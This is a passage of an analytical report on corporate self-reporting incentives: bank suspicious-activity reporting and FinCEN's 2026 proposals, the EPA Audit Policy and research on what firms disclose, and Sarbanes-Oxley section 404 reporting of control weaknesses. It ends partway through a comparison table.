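For evidence, Takáts compares national trends. Estimates of laundering held fairly steady at around 8 percent of American GDP. Total fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering rose until 1999 and then declined.

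These trends fit the model but are weak evidence for it. The data come from one country over a few years, with no comparison group of banks that faced lower fines. Prosecutors' priorities may well have changed after September 2001 for reasons unrelated to the quality of reports. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out cases where a report helped convict a drug dealer of a more serious crime. Prosecutions were already falling three years before FinCEN imposed its first fine for a failure to report, although other fines had been rising. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers his proposals as suggestions for debate.

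The assumption that a report conveys nothing beyond its own existence is also too strong. A real report names people and describes suspicious activity, and investigators can search for either. An awards programme run by FinCEN drew nominations for 42 cases in which agencies had analysed more than 16,000 bank reports, or nearly 400 per case, according to Traders Union's *FinCEN highlights seven BSA-driven cases in law enforcement awards*. These were showpiece cases, but they suggest that investigators often search the reports once they have a suspect. Crying wolf with needless reports does less harm in that situation than when investigators have to read through the reports to decide where to start.

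### Banks under pressure to make money

The bank in this model gains nothing from serving launderers, and Takáts describes banks as "honest informants". Gao and colleagues are less trusting. In their model a bank has safe customers, whom it has already screened, and risky new ones, some of whom may be criminals. Strict reporting lowers the bank's risk of a penalty but drives the risky customers away. A bank that earns little from its ordinary business has more reason to be lax.

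The number of reports could rise or fall as a result. A lax bank reports a smaller share of the laundering it handles, but it may attract so many launderers that it files more reports than a strict one. In the formula R = N × d × r + F, a lower r raises N, and R rises too if N grows enough to outweigh the fall in r. The worst bank may then look like the most diligent if banks are judged by how many reports they file.

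Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing the number of reports per resident across American counties within the same state and year. Counties where a few banks dominated the market, making competition weaker, had fewer reports per resident. Concentration one standard deviation higher went with roughly 11 to 16 percent fewer reports. Counties with more profitable banks also had fewer reports. A one standard deviation higher equity ratio, a measure of banks' financial cushion, went with about 4 percent fewer.

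Poor counties may have both struggling banks and more crime, so these correlations could be misleading. The shale gas boom offers a better test. Drilling brought unexpected money to banks with branches nearby, which also benefited those banks' branches elsewhere. Reports fell in counties in other states where these banks operated. A gas well several states away was unlikely to affect crime in those counties, so this is much stronger evidence of cause than a national trend. The results also held when Gao and colleagues controlled for local crime using the number of reports from casinos and money transmitters.

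They considered two other explanations. The first is that small banks might lack the money for good software and so file many useless reports, but the relationship between profit and reports was concentrated among the largest banks. The second is that the reports might be defensive. They argue that the number of reports should then not predict later violations, yet banks that filed more were more likely to be penalized for money laundering.

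That last argument is not decisive, because a bank with many criminal customers has good reason to file defensively and is also more likely to get into trouble. Filing many reports may also attract examiners. And comparing counties within the same state and year would not show a rise in defensive filing that affected all of them equally. Strict national penalties could therefore be inflating every bank's reports, as Takáts feared, while banks short of profit attract more launderers than their neighbours.

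### Why large fines may still be necessary

A bank that makes money from launderers by being lax may need a larger fine to make it monitor transactions than a bank that doesn't. Suppose that monitoring in the earlier example drives away customers worth 1 per transaction to the bank. The smallest fine that makes the bank monitor and report selectively rises from 744 to about 1,837, still far below the 8,069 at which it would report every transaction. But if those customers are worth more than about 6.7 per transaction, the fine needed exceeds 8,069. No fine then produces selective reporting, so the authority has to choose between a bank that doesn't monitor and one that reports every transaction.

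Recent penalties suggest that modest fines do not always work. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty ever against a securities broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The firm had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier case. That fine was evidently too small, though one case cannot show how large it should have been. TD Bank and its parent company pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to penalties of more than $1.8 billion, according to Traders Union.

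A large fine for wilful misconduct need not cause defensive filing. A bank that looked carefully and honestly judged a customer innocent has little reason to fear the fine if the authority can tell honest mistakes from wilful misconduct. The same applies to a penalty for hiding things from the regulator. In July 2026 New York's financial regulator reached a $50 million settlement with Swedbank and its New York branch, which it said had withheld information about their dealings with the law firm Mossack Fonseca. Morrison Foerster point out that the penalty was for the bank's lack of candour, not the underlying conduct.

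The authority can also punish a failure to look separately from a missed report, much as Arlen and Kraakman recommend for employee misconduct. This helps even when reports are cheap. In the earlier case, where a report costs 0.05 and no single fine works, suppose a separate penalty makes the bank monitor. The fine for a missed report then only has to be large enough to make the bank spend 0.05 when it sees a suspicious signal. Any fine between about 10 and 403 produces selective reporting, and the authority needs no reporting fee. But somebody has to verify that the bank is monitoring, so this approach depends heavily on the quality of the monitoring programme and of the people who test it.

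### The 2026 proposals

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules that separate the design of these programmes from their operation (FinCEN, 2026). A bank "establishes" a programme by designing one with all the required parts, including processes for assessing its own risks. It "maintains" the programme by carrying it out "in all material respects". An authority could still act against any bank that failed to establish a proper programme. Once a bank had established one, the authority could bring an enforcement action or a major supervisory action only for a "significant or systemic" failure to maintain it.

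A monitoring system that missed a large volume of transactions could count as such a failure, and so could persistent neglect of warnings because a bank had too few compliance staff. An isolated or technical lapse would not. The higher threshold would apply only to banks, so it would not have protected a broker-dealer such as UBS Financial Services. Bank regulators acting under FinCEN's authority would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before taking a major supervisory action, and consider its views.

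The other bank regulators issued their matching proposals in April. The Federal Reserve followed with its own on July 7, with the same emphasis on significant or systemic failures, according to Morrison Foerster.

For a bank that already takes the work seriously, the change should reduce defensive filing. One missed report would no longer be likely to lead to a major action, so the bank would have less reason to report a customer it believed innocent. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, and it wants banks to spend more on high-risk customers and less on low-risk ones.

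The industry had asked for much of this. A 2024 draft drew 86 comments, many of which objected to its cost. Banks and their trade associations feared that examiners would punish them for spending less on low-risk customers, and several commenters asked FinCEN to make clear that an effective programme did not have to be perfect. FinCEN withdrew that draft in favour of the new one, which adopts the wording on resources that commenters had requested.

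A bank might design an impressive programme and then run it badly without reaching a systemic failure. FinCEN anticipate this worry and deny that the rule would permit "paper programs". A bank would fail the design requirement if its own tests showed a type of customer to be high-risk but it went on treating that type as low-risk. This safeguard works only if the bank has run a test that could reveal the problem. The findings of Gao and colleagues are a reason for concern, because the banks most tempted to be lax would have more freedom to decide where the risks lie.

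The proposal also encourages banks to try machine learning and generative AI, and responsible experiments would not by themselves increase the risk of a major action. Better software could make the bank's signal more accurate, which widens the range of fines that work in Takáts's model. It could also make reports much cheaper to write, which narrows the range or eliminates it. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

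No final version of these rules seems to have appeared by the end of November. American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar in September on how to prepare before a final rule, and Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposed in late October. In November FinCEN proposed a separate change that would let banks obtain information about the owners of corporate customers from third parties, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

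### Who may test a programme, and what they may question

The proposal keeps the requirement for independent testing and makes the wording uniform across types of institution. A bank may use outside auditors, its own internal audit department or, if it has neither, employees who do not work on the function being tested. The compliance officer and anyone who reports to that officer generally may not conduct the test. An outside consultant who wrote the bank's policies or trained its staff may have a conflict of interest. Small institutions with simple business may share a tester. A government examination does not count as the bank's independent test.

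Some existing rules, such as those for broker-dealers and mutual funds, require outside testers to be "qualified". FinCEN would drop the word as unnecessary but would still expect testers to know the law and the institution's risks.

The tester has to judge whether the programme is effective, whether the bank spends its resources in line with its risk assessment, and what needs fixing. But testing should use objective criteria, and according to FinCEN, an auditor should not "substitute his or her own subjective judgment in place of the financial institution". The same restraint applies to government examiners. It is sensible because a bank that expects auditors to second-guess every decision will file reports defensively to satisfy them, just as it would to avoid a fine.

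Checking a bank's reporting is difficult because suspicion is a matter of judgment. Suppose a bank rates import businesses as low-risk because it has rarely reported one, and it has rarely reported one because its software hardly screens them. Testers can easily confirm that the bank has a risk assessment, that it covers importers and that the staff follow it. To discover the mistake, they would have to sample importers' transactions that the bank never reported and judge for themselves which were suspicious.

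This back-check would provide an estimate of missed reports. FinCEN's description of independent testing does not mention such a check. A tester could perhaps carry it out using objective criteria that the bank had accepted in advance, such as a fixed list of warning signs. Without such criteria, a bank could dismiss the results as subjective, and a tester who hoped to keep the bank as a client might prefer not to argue.

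## Environmental violations: lower penalties for firms that disclose

American banks must monitor their customers, but environmental law often lets factories decide how thoroughly to audit themselves. The EPA's Audit Policy is meant to influence that decision by reducing penalties for firms that disclose violations. Three decades of experience suggest that firms will disclose violations, but mostly minor ones.

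### Coors and the state audit laws

Colorado sought fines from Coors over emissions that the company had found and reported itself. In several well-publicized cases of this kind, a firm discovered that a practice it had thought harmless was illegal, told the regulator and then faced a large fine. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, these cases led companies to call for protection, and a number of states granted it.

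The state laws offer two kinds of protection. A privilege keeps a firm's audit documents out of court, and an immunity spares the firm a penalty if it reports and corrects a violation. Suppose a brewery's auditors write a memo about a leaking valve. Under a privilege, the state can't use the memo as evidence but can still fine the brewery if it learns about the leak some other way. Under an immunity, the brewery pays no fine if it reports and repairs the leak.

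Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993. By August 2001 the EPA listed 26 states with audit laws. Twenty of them, including Colorado, had both a privilege and an immunity, five had only a privilege, and Rhode Island had only an immunity. The EPA described such laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that adopted them.

A privilege makes it harder for anyone outside the firm to judge how well it searched, because the audit report is usually the best evidence. The privilege would also hinder Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal to lower penalties when inspectors find an audit report, unless the firm chose to release the report.

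Many states still have audit laws. Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits* notes that these laws typically give no immunity from federal enforcement, and that only some make audit findings privileged. The Texas Audit Act gives immunity from state civil and administrative penalties to companies that audit themselves and disclose what they find, according to Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits*. A Texas refinery that receives this immunity may still face enforcement by the EPA.

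### What a firm must do, and what it saves

The EPA issued its own policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The revised text still applied in early 2026, according to Mondaq's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*.

According to the EPA, civil fines for environmental violations generally have two parts. The "gravity" part reflects how serious the violation was, and the other recovers what the firm gained by breaking the law, such as the money it saved by not buying a filter. A firm that meets all nine of the policy's conditions doesn't pay the gravity part, and a firm that fails only the systematic discovery condition has that part reduced by 75 percent.

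Suppose a factory would ordinarily pay $200,000 for the gravity of a violation and $50,000 for the money it saved by buying a filter late. If it found the violation through a regular audit, it would pay at most $50,000. If an employee found the violation by chance, it would pay up to $100,000. The EPA keeps the right to collect the $50,000 in both cases, because otherwise the factory would have an advantage over competitors that bought the filter on time. It may waive this part of a penalty when the amount is insignificant.

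The firm must disclose within 21 days of when any officer, employee or agent first has a reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. A company whose technicians don't pass on bad news can therefore miss the deadline before a manager hears of the problem. The 60 days for correction start at the same point. The firm must also take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency.

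A firm gets no relief under the policy if the regulator would probably have found the violation anyway, if the same facility had a closely related violation in the past three years, or if the firm had a pattern of violations across its sites over five years. The policy also excludes violations that cause serious actual harm, create an imminent danger to people or the environment, or breach an existing order or settlement.

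The discovery must also be voluntary, so a violation found through monitoring, sampling or auditing required by law does not qualify. For example, if a permit requires a power plant to measure its emissions, the plant does not get a lower penalty for reporting that those measurements exceeded the limit.

### How the EPA handles disclosures

Firms have submitted most disclosures through an online system called eDisclosure since the end of 2015. The EPA said in its launch notice that the large number of disclosures had made it hard to resolve them promptly. eDisclosure sorts them into two categories, which the EPA treats very differently.

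Category 1 covers most violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires firms to tell authorities about the hazardous chemicals they hold. A firm that forgot to file a chemical inventory, for example, can certify that it meets every condition, and the system automatically issues a notice that it owes no civil penalty. The EPA spot-checks these disclosures. Category 2 covers nearly everything else, including illegal emissions. Here the firm receives only an acknowledgement. The EPA doesn't decide whether the firm qualifies for relief until the agency considers enforcement, so the firm may wait indefinitely to learn whether it will pay a penalty.

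Neither route involves much checking of how well the firm searched. Since 1986 the EPA has promised not to routinely request audit reports, so that firms need not fear writing them. In 2022 the EPA Office of Inspector General warned in *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* that the agency could not ensure that it screened disclosures effectively. It was also concerned that some disclosures did not seem to meet the conditions for relief, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Increases Scrutiny of Self-Reporting Through the eDisclosure System*.

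The EPA received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners of facilities in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026). The yearly number has stayed between 527 and 665 since 2016. The number of facilities covered varies far more, from 540 in 2024 to 1,901 in 2019, because one company may disclose the same mistake at hundreds of sites. For comparison, the EPA carried out 8,296 inspections in 2025.

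In a December 2025 memorandum, the EPA told its enforcement staff to put "compliance first" and resolve violations quickly, partly by using the incentives for audits and disclosure, according to Sidley's *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (2025). Law firms have urged clients to take advantage of this policy. Butler Snow's *EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity For Regulated Entities* (2026), for example, advises companies in Tennessee to disclose while it lasts. The latest figures cover fiscal year 2025, which ended before the memorandum was issued, so they cannot show whether it has had any effect.

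Lenient enforcement could also make disclosure less attractive, since a discount is worth little to a firm that expects no fine. EDGI's *EPA’s Enforcement Report Press Release*, a critical commentary on the agency's figures, counted 3,288 administrative cases concluded in the year from January 21, 2025. About 69 percent carried no federal penalty, compared with 62 percent the year before and 29 percent in 2021. The mix of cases changes from year to year, so these shares are only a rough measure of leniency.

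### Mostly paperwork

By October 1999 about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as proof of success. Pfaff and Sanchirico were sceptical, partly because of a case the EPA had publicized. The telephone company GTE had disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities. In 511 of them, GTE had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, and in the other 89 it lacked plans for preventing diesel spills. Ten other telecommunications companies then reached agreements over 1,300 violations, again mostly failures to report.

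One case could be unusual, so Pfaff and Sanchirico obtained the files of 137 cases that the EPA had handled under the policy between 1994 and 1999, covering about 3,400 violations. They compared these with the EPA's records of ordinary enforcement over the same years. Those records covered about 19,700 violations in administrative cases, which the agency decides itself, and 1,622 in court cases.

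Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5 percent of the violations in the policy cases and 17.0 percent of those in ordinary enforcement. One section of the emergency planning law, on notifying authorities about potential risks, accounted for 58 percent of the disclosed violations but hardly appeared in ordinary cases. The most common violation in administrative cases was discharging pollutants into water without authorization, which hardly any firms disclosed.

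| | Audit Policy cases | Administrative cases | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share concerning reporting or records | 91.5% | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| Share under the emergency planning law | 72.2% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Average fine per violation, before any Audit Policy reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

The difference is too large to be explained by flaws in the records. Many ordinary cases had no code for the type of violation, but even if every uncoded violation had concerned reporting, reporting violations would have made up only about 35 percent of the total in ordinary enforcement. Three very large disclosures, out of 137 cases, supplied more than 40 percent of the violations and could also have distorted the result, so Pfaff and Sanchirico repeated the comparison using only the first violation in each case. The two main kinds of reporting violation still made up more than 70 percent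 of the disclosed group.

### Fines as a measure of severity

A reporting violation can be serious. Firefighters who don't know that a warehouse contains a toxic chemical may be in more danger from the missing form than from a slow leak of a milder chemical. Pfaff and Sanchirico used the size of the fine to compare the seriousness of reporting violations and leaks.

For disclosed violations, the study used the fine that the EPA would have proposed under its standard rules, before subtracting the reward for disclosure. The fine that firms actually paid would not have measured how serious a violation was, because even a serious one could have ended with a payment of zero. The average proposed fine was about a third of the average fine in administrative cases and about 1 percent of the average in court cases. Disclosed violations usually had lower fines even when the firms had broken the same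 provision. Average fines were available for both groups for eight of the ten provisions that disclosing firms broke most often, and disclosed violations had the lower average for six of the eight.

Fines are still an imperfect measure. The EPA's formula takes account of the violator's size and whether it has already remedied the problem. Firms under the Audit Policy have to remedy violations promptly, which may lower some of their proposed fines. This could explain part of the gap between $5,674 and $17,800, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

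The comparison also covers only what firms told the EPA. A factory may audit itself, find a serious leak and repair it without reporting it, which Pfaff and Sanchirico point out might count as a regulatory success. Another factory may find a leak and neither fix nor report it. Neither leak appears in the data, so nobody can tell from the 137 cases how many audits firms did or how many serious problems an average audit found. The figures show that the policy brought few serious violations to the EPA's attention, but self-audits may have found more.

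The pattern seems to have continued after the 1990s. In 2018, more than half of the roughly 545 electronic disclosures a year involved the emergency planning law, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018).

### Why firms keep serious violations to themselves

The structure of the discount may explain much of this. Let F be the whole fine, x the share of it that reflects gravity, and p the chance that the EPA finds the violation if the firm keeps quiet. A firm that discloses escapes the gravity part and pays (1 − x)F. A firm that keeps quiet expects to pay pF. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when

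x > 1 − p

In GTE's case, the gravity part of the fine was $2.38 million and the economic gain from not reporting the batteries was only $52,264, so x, the gravity part's share of the fine, was about 98 percent. GTE could expect to save money by disclosing if it thought the EPA had more than about a 2 percent chance of finding out. If a factory had avoided buying expensive pollution controls, and half of its fine would be economic gain, it could expect to save money by disclosing only if the chance of detection was above 50 percent. Raising all fines tenfold would not change either threshold.

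The cost of correction makes the difference larger. Filing a late form is cheap, while installing a scrubber may cost millions. If correction costs k, and a firm must also pay this when the EPA catches it, disclosure is cheaper when

F × (p − (1 − x)) > (1 − p) × k

A higher fine now helps, but only for a violation that passes the first test. For the factory, where x is one half and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the left side is negative at any fine.

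Pfaff and Sanchirico offer several other explanations. Finding a missing form may be easier than finding a leak. A firm that discloses illegal emissions may also face a private lawsuit over the harm, but a lawsuit is less likely after a firm has corrected a reporting violation. Pfaff and Sanchirico asked EPA staff whether firms disclose trivial violations as a distraction and received no clear answer.

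The policy's conditions probably contribute too. They exclude violations that caused serious harm and any that a firm found through legally required monitoring. Both exclusions are likely to remove more pollution violations than paperwork violations.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the EPA experiment with their scheme for reducing fines without requiring disclosure. They also suggest that it announce in selected areas that disclosure will not affect future inspections. If firms there stopped disclosing trivial violations, that would be evidence that the disclosures had been meant as a distraction.

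### Do inspections make firms come forward?

If the formula is right, firms should disclose more when they think inspectors will catch them, because that raises p. Consistent with this, many firms that audited themselves told the EPA that a main reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors did.

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, tested the idea by comparing facilities that had disclosed violations with facilities that had not, using a comprehensive data set on the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently experienced one of several kinds of enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Both the threat of enforcement and immunity therefore seem to matter, roughly as the theory predicts.

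*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (Stretesky 2006), a study in the journal *Criminology*, found no link between enforcement and use of the Audit Policy.

Self-selection could bias a study's results in either direction. Inspectors tend to visit factories where they suspect trouble, and a factory with more trouble has more to disclose, so inspections and disclosures could rise together even if neither affected the other. But inspections could also hide a real effect by leaving factories with fewer violations to disclose, because the policy gives no relief for anything the regulator has already found.

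Stafford's study of hazardous waste, *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), supports Short and Toffel. She found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose than those with little chance of inspection. The same selection problem applies, but together the two studies make it somewhat more likely than not that inspections encourage disclosure.

National figures don't show how much disclosure depends on the threat of inspection. The EPA's inspections fell from 8,173 in fiscal year 2019 to 3,201 in 2020 and 3,305 in 2021, during the pandemic. Disclosures fell from 635 to 575 and then rose to 665, the highest number of the decade. The rise is only weak evidence that firms have reasons to disclose other than fear of the next visit, because the agency reported far more off-site monitoring in those years and firms presumably expected inspectors to return. The figures also don't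 separate disclosures of emissions from disclosures of missing forms, and by the formula, a firm needs very little fear of detection to disclose a missing form.

### What firms do after they disclose

A firm that uses the policy has to take steps to prevent the violation from happening again, but its efforts may not be sincere. Short and Toffel (2010) studied when commitments to self-regulate lead to real improvement, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

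Together with the 2008 study, this result suggests that enforcement produces more disclosures, but that a plant that comes forward because it is in trouble may do little afterwards. The threat may not be the reason, though, because regulators threaten the plants with the worst problems. Given what the study found about poor compliance records, those plants might have failed to improve even if they had made the commitment without being threatened.

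Toffel and Short also asked whether disclosure is a sign that a firm polices itself well. They found that regulators treated it as a sign of this and shifted their attention away from firms that had disclosed. Those firms later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seemed justified.

It is hard to tell whether disclosure contributed to the improvement. A plant might hire a new environmental manager who orders an audit, discloses what it finds and replaces the old equipment. That plant would have become cleaner without the Audit Policy. Comparing it with plants of the same size, industry and past record would not account for the manager's intentions. Fewer inspections can also make compliance look better than it is, because violations go undetected. But environmental performance improved too, which makes fewer inspections less likely to be the full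 explanation.

Whether disclosure causes firms to improve may not matter much to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors. If firms that disclose are usually improving, it makes sense to inspect them less either way. This works only while firms disclose for honest reasons. Once they learn that disclosing keeps inspectors away, firms with something to hide have reason to disclose too.

In Stafford's study of hazardous waste, facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards, in addition to any reduction in their fines. Facilities with poor records benefited more than those with good ones, perhaps because good facilities had few inspections to lose. Even so, the largest reward went to the facilities that most needed monitoring. Stafford concluded that facilities may be able to disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement.

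This fits her argument that disclosure can replace deliberate compliance, but her data show only that the reward exists, not that companies exploit it to keep breaking the law on purpose. Showing that would require measuring deliberate violations at facilities that inspectors had stopped visiting. Random inspections of firms that have recently disclosed would provide this measure and also make strategic disclosure less attractive.

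### Disclosure of crimes

The EPA also promises not to recommend prosecution of firms that disclose criminal violations and meet the relevant conditions, and the Department of Justice now makes a similar offer for corporate crime generally. On March 10, 2026, the department issued its first department-wide policy, which covers all its corporate criminal enforcement except the Antitrust Division's work on competition law, according to Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). A company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly receives a declination, which means it is not prosecuted. Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy all criminal cases* explains that the company then pays no penalty and does not have to accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors can choose whether to decline a case if the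 misconduct was pervasive or especially serious, or if the company has offended before. A company that narrowly fails to qualify can receive a reduced penalty, although the reduction is smaller than before, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. No count of declinations under the new policy seems to be public, so it is too early to tell whether companies are disclosing serious crimes or minor offenses comparable to GTE's battery violations.

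## Listed companies: reporting weaknesses in their own financial controls

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must examine their financial controls every year and publish the result, whereas the EPA lets factories decide whether to audit themselves. Many listed companies must also pay an outside auditor to examine the controls. Yet most companies whose weak controls led to errors in their accounts had told investors that the controls were effective.

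### What section 404 requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 of the Act concerns internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep a company's published accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve any large payment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has proposed exempting many more companies from part of the section. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) describes the current rules.

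Section 404(a) requires a company's management to state in each annual report whether the controls were effective at year-end. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment. In practice, the auditor tests the controls itself and signs an opinion on them.

Nearly every listed company must make the 404(a) assessment, but many smaller ones don't need the attestation. A company is exempt if its public float (the market value of the shares that outside investors hold) is below $75 million, or if its float is below $700 million and its annual revenue is below $100 million. Most newly listed companies are also exempt for up to five years.

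An exempt company still needs an audit of its accounts. The auditor has to understand the controls well enough to plan that audit, and must tell management and the board's audit committee in writing about any serious weakness it notices. But it doesn't have to test the controls thoroughly enough to give an opinion on them.

### One weakness, from test to disclosure

A material weakness is a fault in the controls, or a combination of faults, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

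Suppose a software company sells three-year contracts. The revenue it can record each year depends on the contract terms, and can change if a salesperson promises that the customer may cancel. The company therefore has an accountant review every contract above $1 million. In July its internal testers check 25 of these contracts and find no evidence that six of them were reviewed. The accountant who did the reviews left in the spring, and nobody took over.

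The testers check the six contracts and find that the company recorded the revenue correctly. The fault may still be a material weakness, because its classification depends on what could have gone wrong. If large contracts bring in $50 million a year and the company's annual profit is $20 million, a few mistakes could seriously mislead investors. But the company may have a second control, such as a monthly comparison of recorded revenue with customers' payments, that would have caught mistakes of that size. The fault might then be a lesser deficiency, which the company need not publish. Managers have to estimate how likely an error is and how large it could be, so those who would rather not disclose the fault have some room to justify calling it a lesser deficiency.

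The company can hire a new reviewer in August and have the testers check the control again in November. If the control works by then, management can report at year-end that the controls are effective. As the SEC notes, the annual assessment may therefore omit a weakness that the company found and repaired within the year. Section 302 of the Act also requires executives to evaluate controls every quarter and disclose material weaknesses, so the company may have to repair the weakness sooner to avoid disclosing it.

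If the repair is unfinished at the end of the year, management must report that the controls are ineffective and describe the weakness. If the outside auditor agrees, it gives an adverse opinion on the controls. It may still approve the accounts after checking the contracts directly. If management omits a weakness that the auditor has found, the auditor must disclose the omission in its report.

Auditors and managers almost never disagree publicly about whether a company's financial controls are effective. SEC staff found only two disagreements in a database covering all companies with assessments from both. The staff did not find this surprising, because each side tells the other about any weakness it discovers. But agreement between auditors and managers doesn't show that both are right, since an auditor may miss the same weakness as management.

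### How often companies report a weakness

When a company reports that its controls are effective, investors can't easily tell whether it has missed or hidden a weakness. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had issued restatements, which correct published accounts, for errors that could be traced to weak controls. They then looked up the control reports that had accompanied the original accounts. Like the inspector general's study of hospitals, this method starts with problems known to have existed.

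According to Rice and Weber's summary of the paper, only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong, and this share had declined over time. In the formula R = N × d × r + F, d × r was therefore about 0.32 for these companies. If they had detected half of their weaknesses, for example, they would have reported about 65 percent of those.

Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were larger, needed outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had reported problems before, had recently changed their auditor or management, or had an auditor that put in more effort.

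Much of this fits the incentives of those involved. A company about to sell new shares has a lot to lose from bad news, while a new finance director can blame a weakness on a predecessor. An auditor that earns large fees for other work may be reluctant to upset the client. But the study shows only correlations, and Rice and Weber are particularly cautious about the result for large audit firms. These firms might catch errors before publication at clients that admit weaknesses. Those clients would never need a restatement, so the large firms' clients in the sample would mainly be the less candid ones.

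*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* found a similar pattern in the first year of reporting. It compared 56 companies that admitted weaknesses only in amended reports for 2004 with 344 that admitted them in their original reports. Larger companies, clients of the four largest audit firms and companies with a higher share of non-audit fees were again more likely to have missed the weakness at first.

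The 32.4 percent figure may be too low for companies in general, because a company that promptly reported and repaired a weakness may have avoided the error that would have put it in the sample. But the sample also excludes companies whose errors nobody has discovered, and these are unlikely to have reported many weaknesses. It is therefore hard to say what share of all material weaknesses investors hear about.

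### Penalties after candour and after silence

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found no evidence that companies that had to correct their accounts were penalised more if they had concealed a control weakness than if they had warned investors of it. Shareholder lawsuits and changes of management and auditor were all more likely at companies that had reported a weakness beforehand. The results for SEC sanctions pointed the same way but were weaker.

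The sample contained 659 companies that issued restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010, according to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015). Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement. Rice and colleagues suggest that an earlier report makes it difficult for managers to claim later that they didn't know about the problem. If the software company had reported its missing contract reviews, shareholders could use the report to show that its managers knew revenue might be wrong.

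Companies that reported weaknesses may have had worse ones, or larger errors to correct, than companies that didn't report. Rice and Weber had found that companies in poor financial health were more likely to report, and such companies may attract lawsuits whatever they disclose. The study therefore doesn't prove that reporting caused the penalties. These differences between the two groups could also hide a modest penalty for not reporting. Still, the results give a company little reason to fear staying silent.

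A small calculation shows how this could discourage a company from looking. Suppose a company has a weakness that it doesn't know about, with a 10 percent chance of leading to a restatement. Finding the weakness costs $0.5 million and repairing it costs $1 million, after which the chance of a restatement falls to 2 percent. The repair will not be finished in time to avoid disclosure. If a restatement costs the company $20 million in penalties whether or not it gave warning, its expected costs are

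not looking: 0.10 × 20 = $2.0 million

looking, repairing and reporting: 0.5 + 1 + 0.02 × 20 = $1.9 million

The company is slightly better off looking. But if a restatement after an earlier report costs $30 million, looking costs 0.5 + 1 + 0.02 × 30 = $2.1 million, and the company is better off not looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico described a similar problem for factories, although in their case looking raised the chance of detection rather than the penalty.

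Section 404 weakens the incentive not to look for weaknesses in two ways. A company can't lawfully skip the assessment, so it can choose only how thoroughly to test, and at larger companies the outside auditor will test as well. A company can also avoid disclosing a weakness by repairing it quickly, which is a reason to test early in the year. The incentive not to look is therefore strongest for faults that take a long time to repair, such as an outdated accounting system.

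A dishonest company could also find the weakness, repair it and conceal it. In the example, this would cost $1.9 million, even where companies are penalized for reporting weaknesses. The company's executives would have to sign a false report. Some executives have a stronger motive for concealment than avoiding embarrassment. Ege, who co-wrote a study of control weaknesses and financial fraud, suggested in a release from the American Accounting Association (2017) that the findings might explain some companies' reluctance to report.

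Rice and colleagues want stricter enforcement against companies that fail to report weaknesses, according to the American Accounting Association. They concede that this will be difficult because assessing controls involves so much judgment. A heavy fine for every missed weakness could also lead companies to report doubtful ones to be safe, as banks do with transactions. Penalizing managers who knew of a weakness and certified the controls anyway would carry less risk of this, but the penalty would not apply to managers who had avoided finding out.

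### Companies with and without attestation

If attestation works, companies that have it should have better controls than companies that don't. SEC staff compared companies of different sizes between 2021 and 2024. The restatement figures in the table cover 2021 to 2023, count only corrections of material errors, and exclude most newly listed companies.

| | Float of $700 million or more | Float of $75 million to $700 million | Smaller or low-revenue companies |
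|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation required | Yes | Usually | No |
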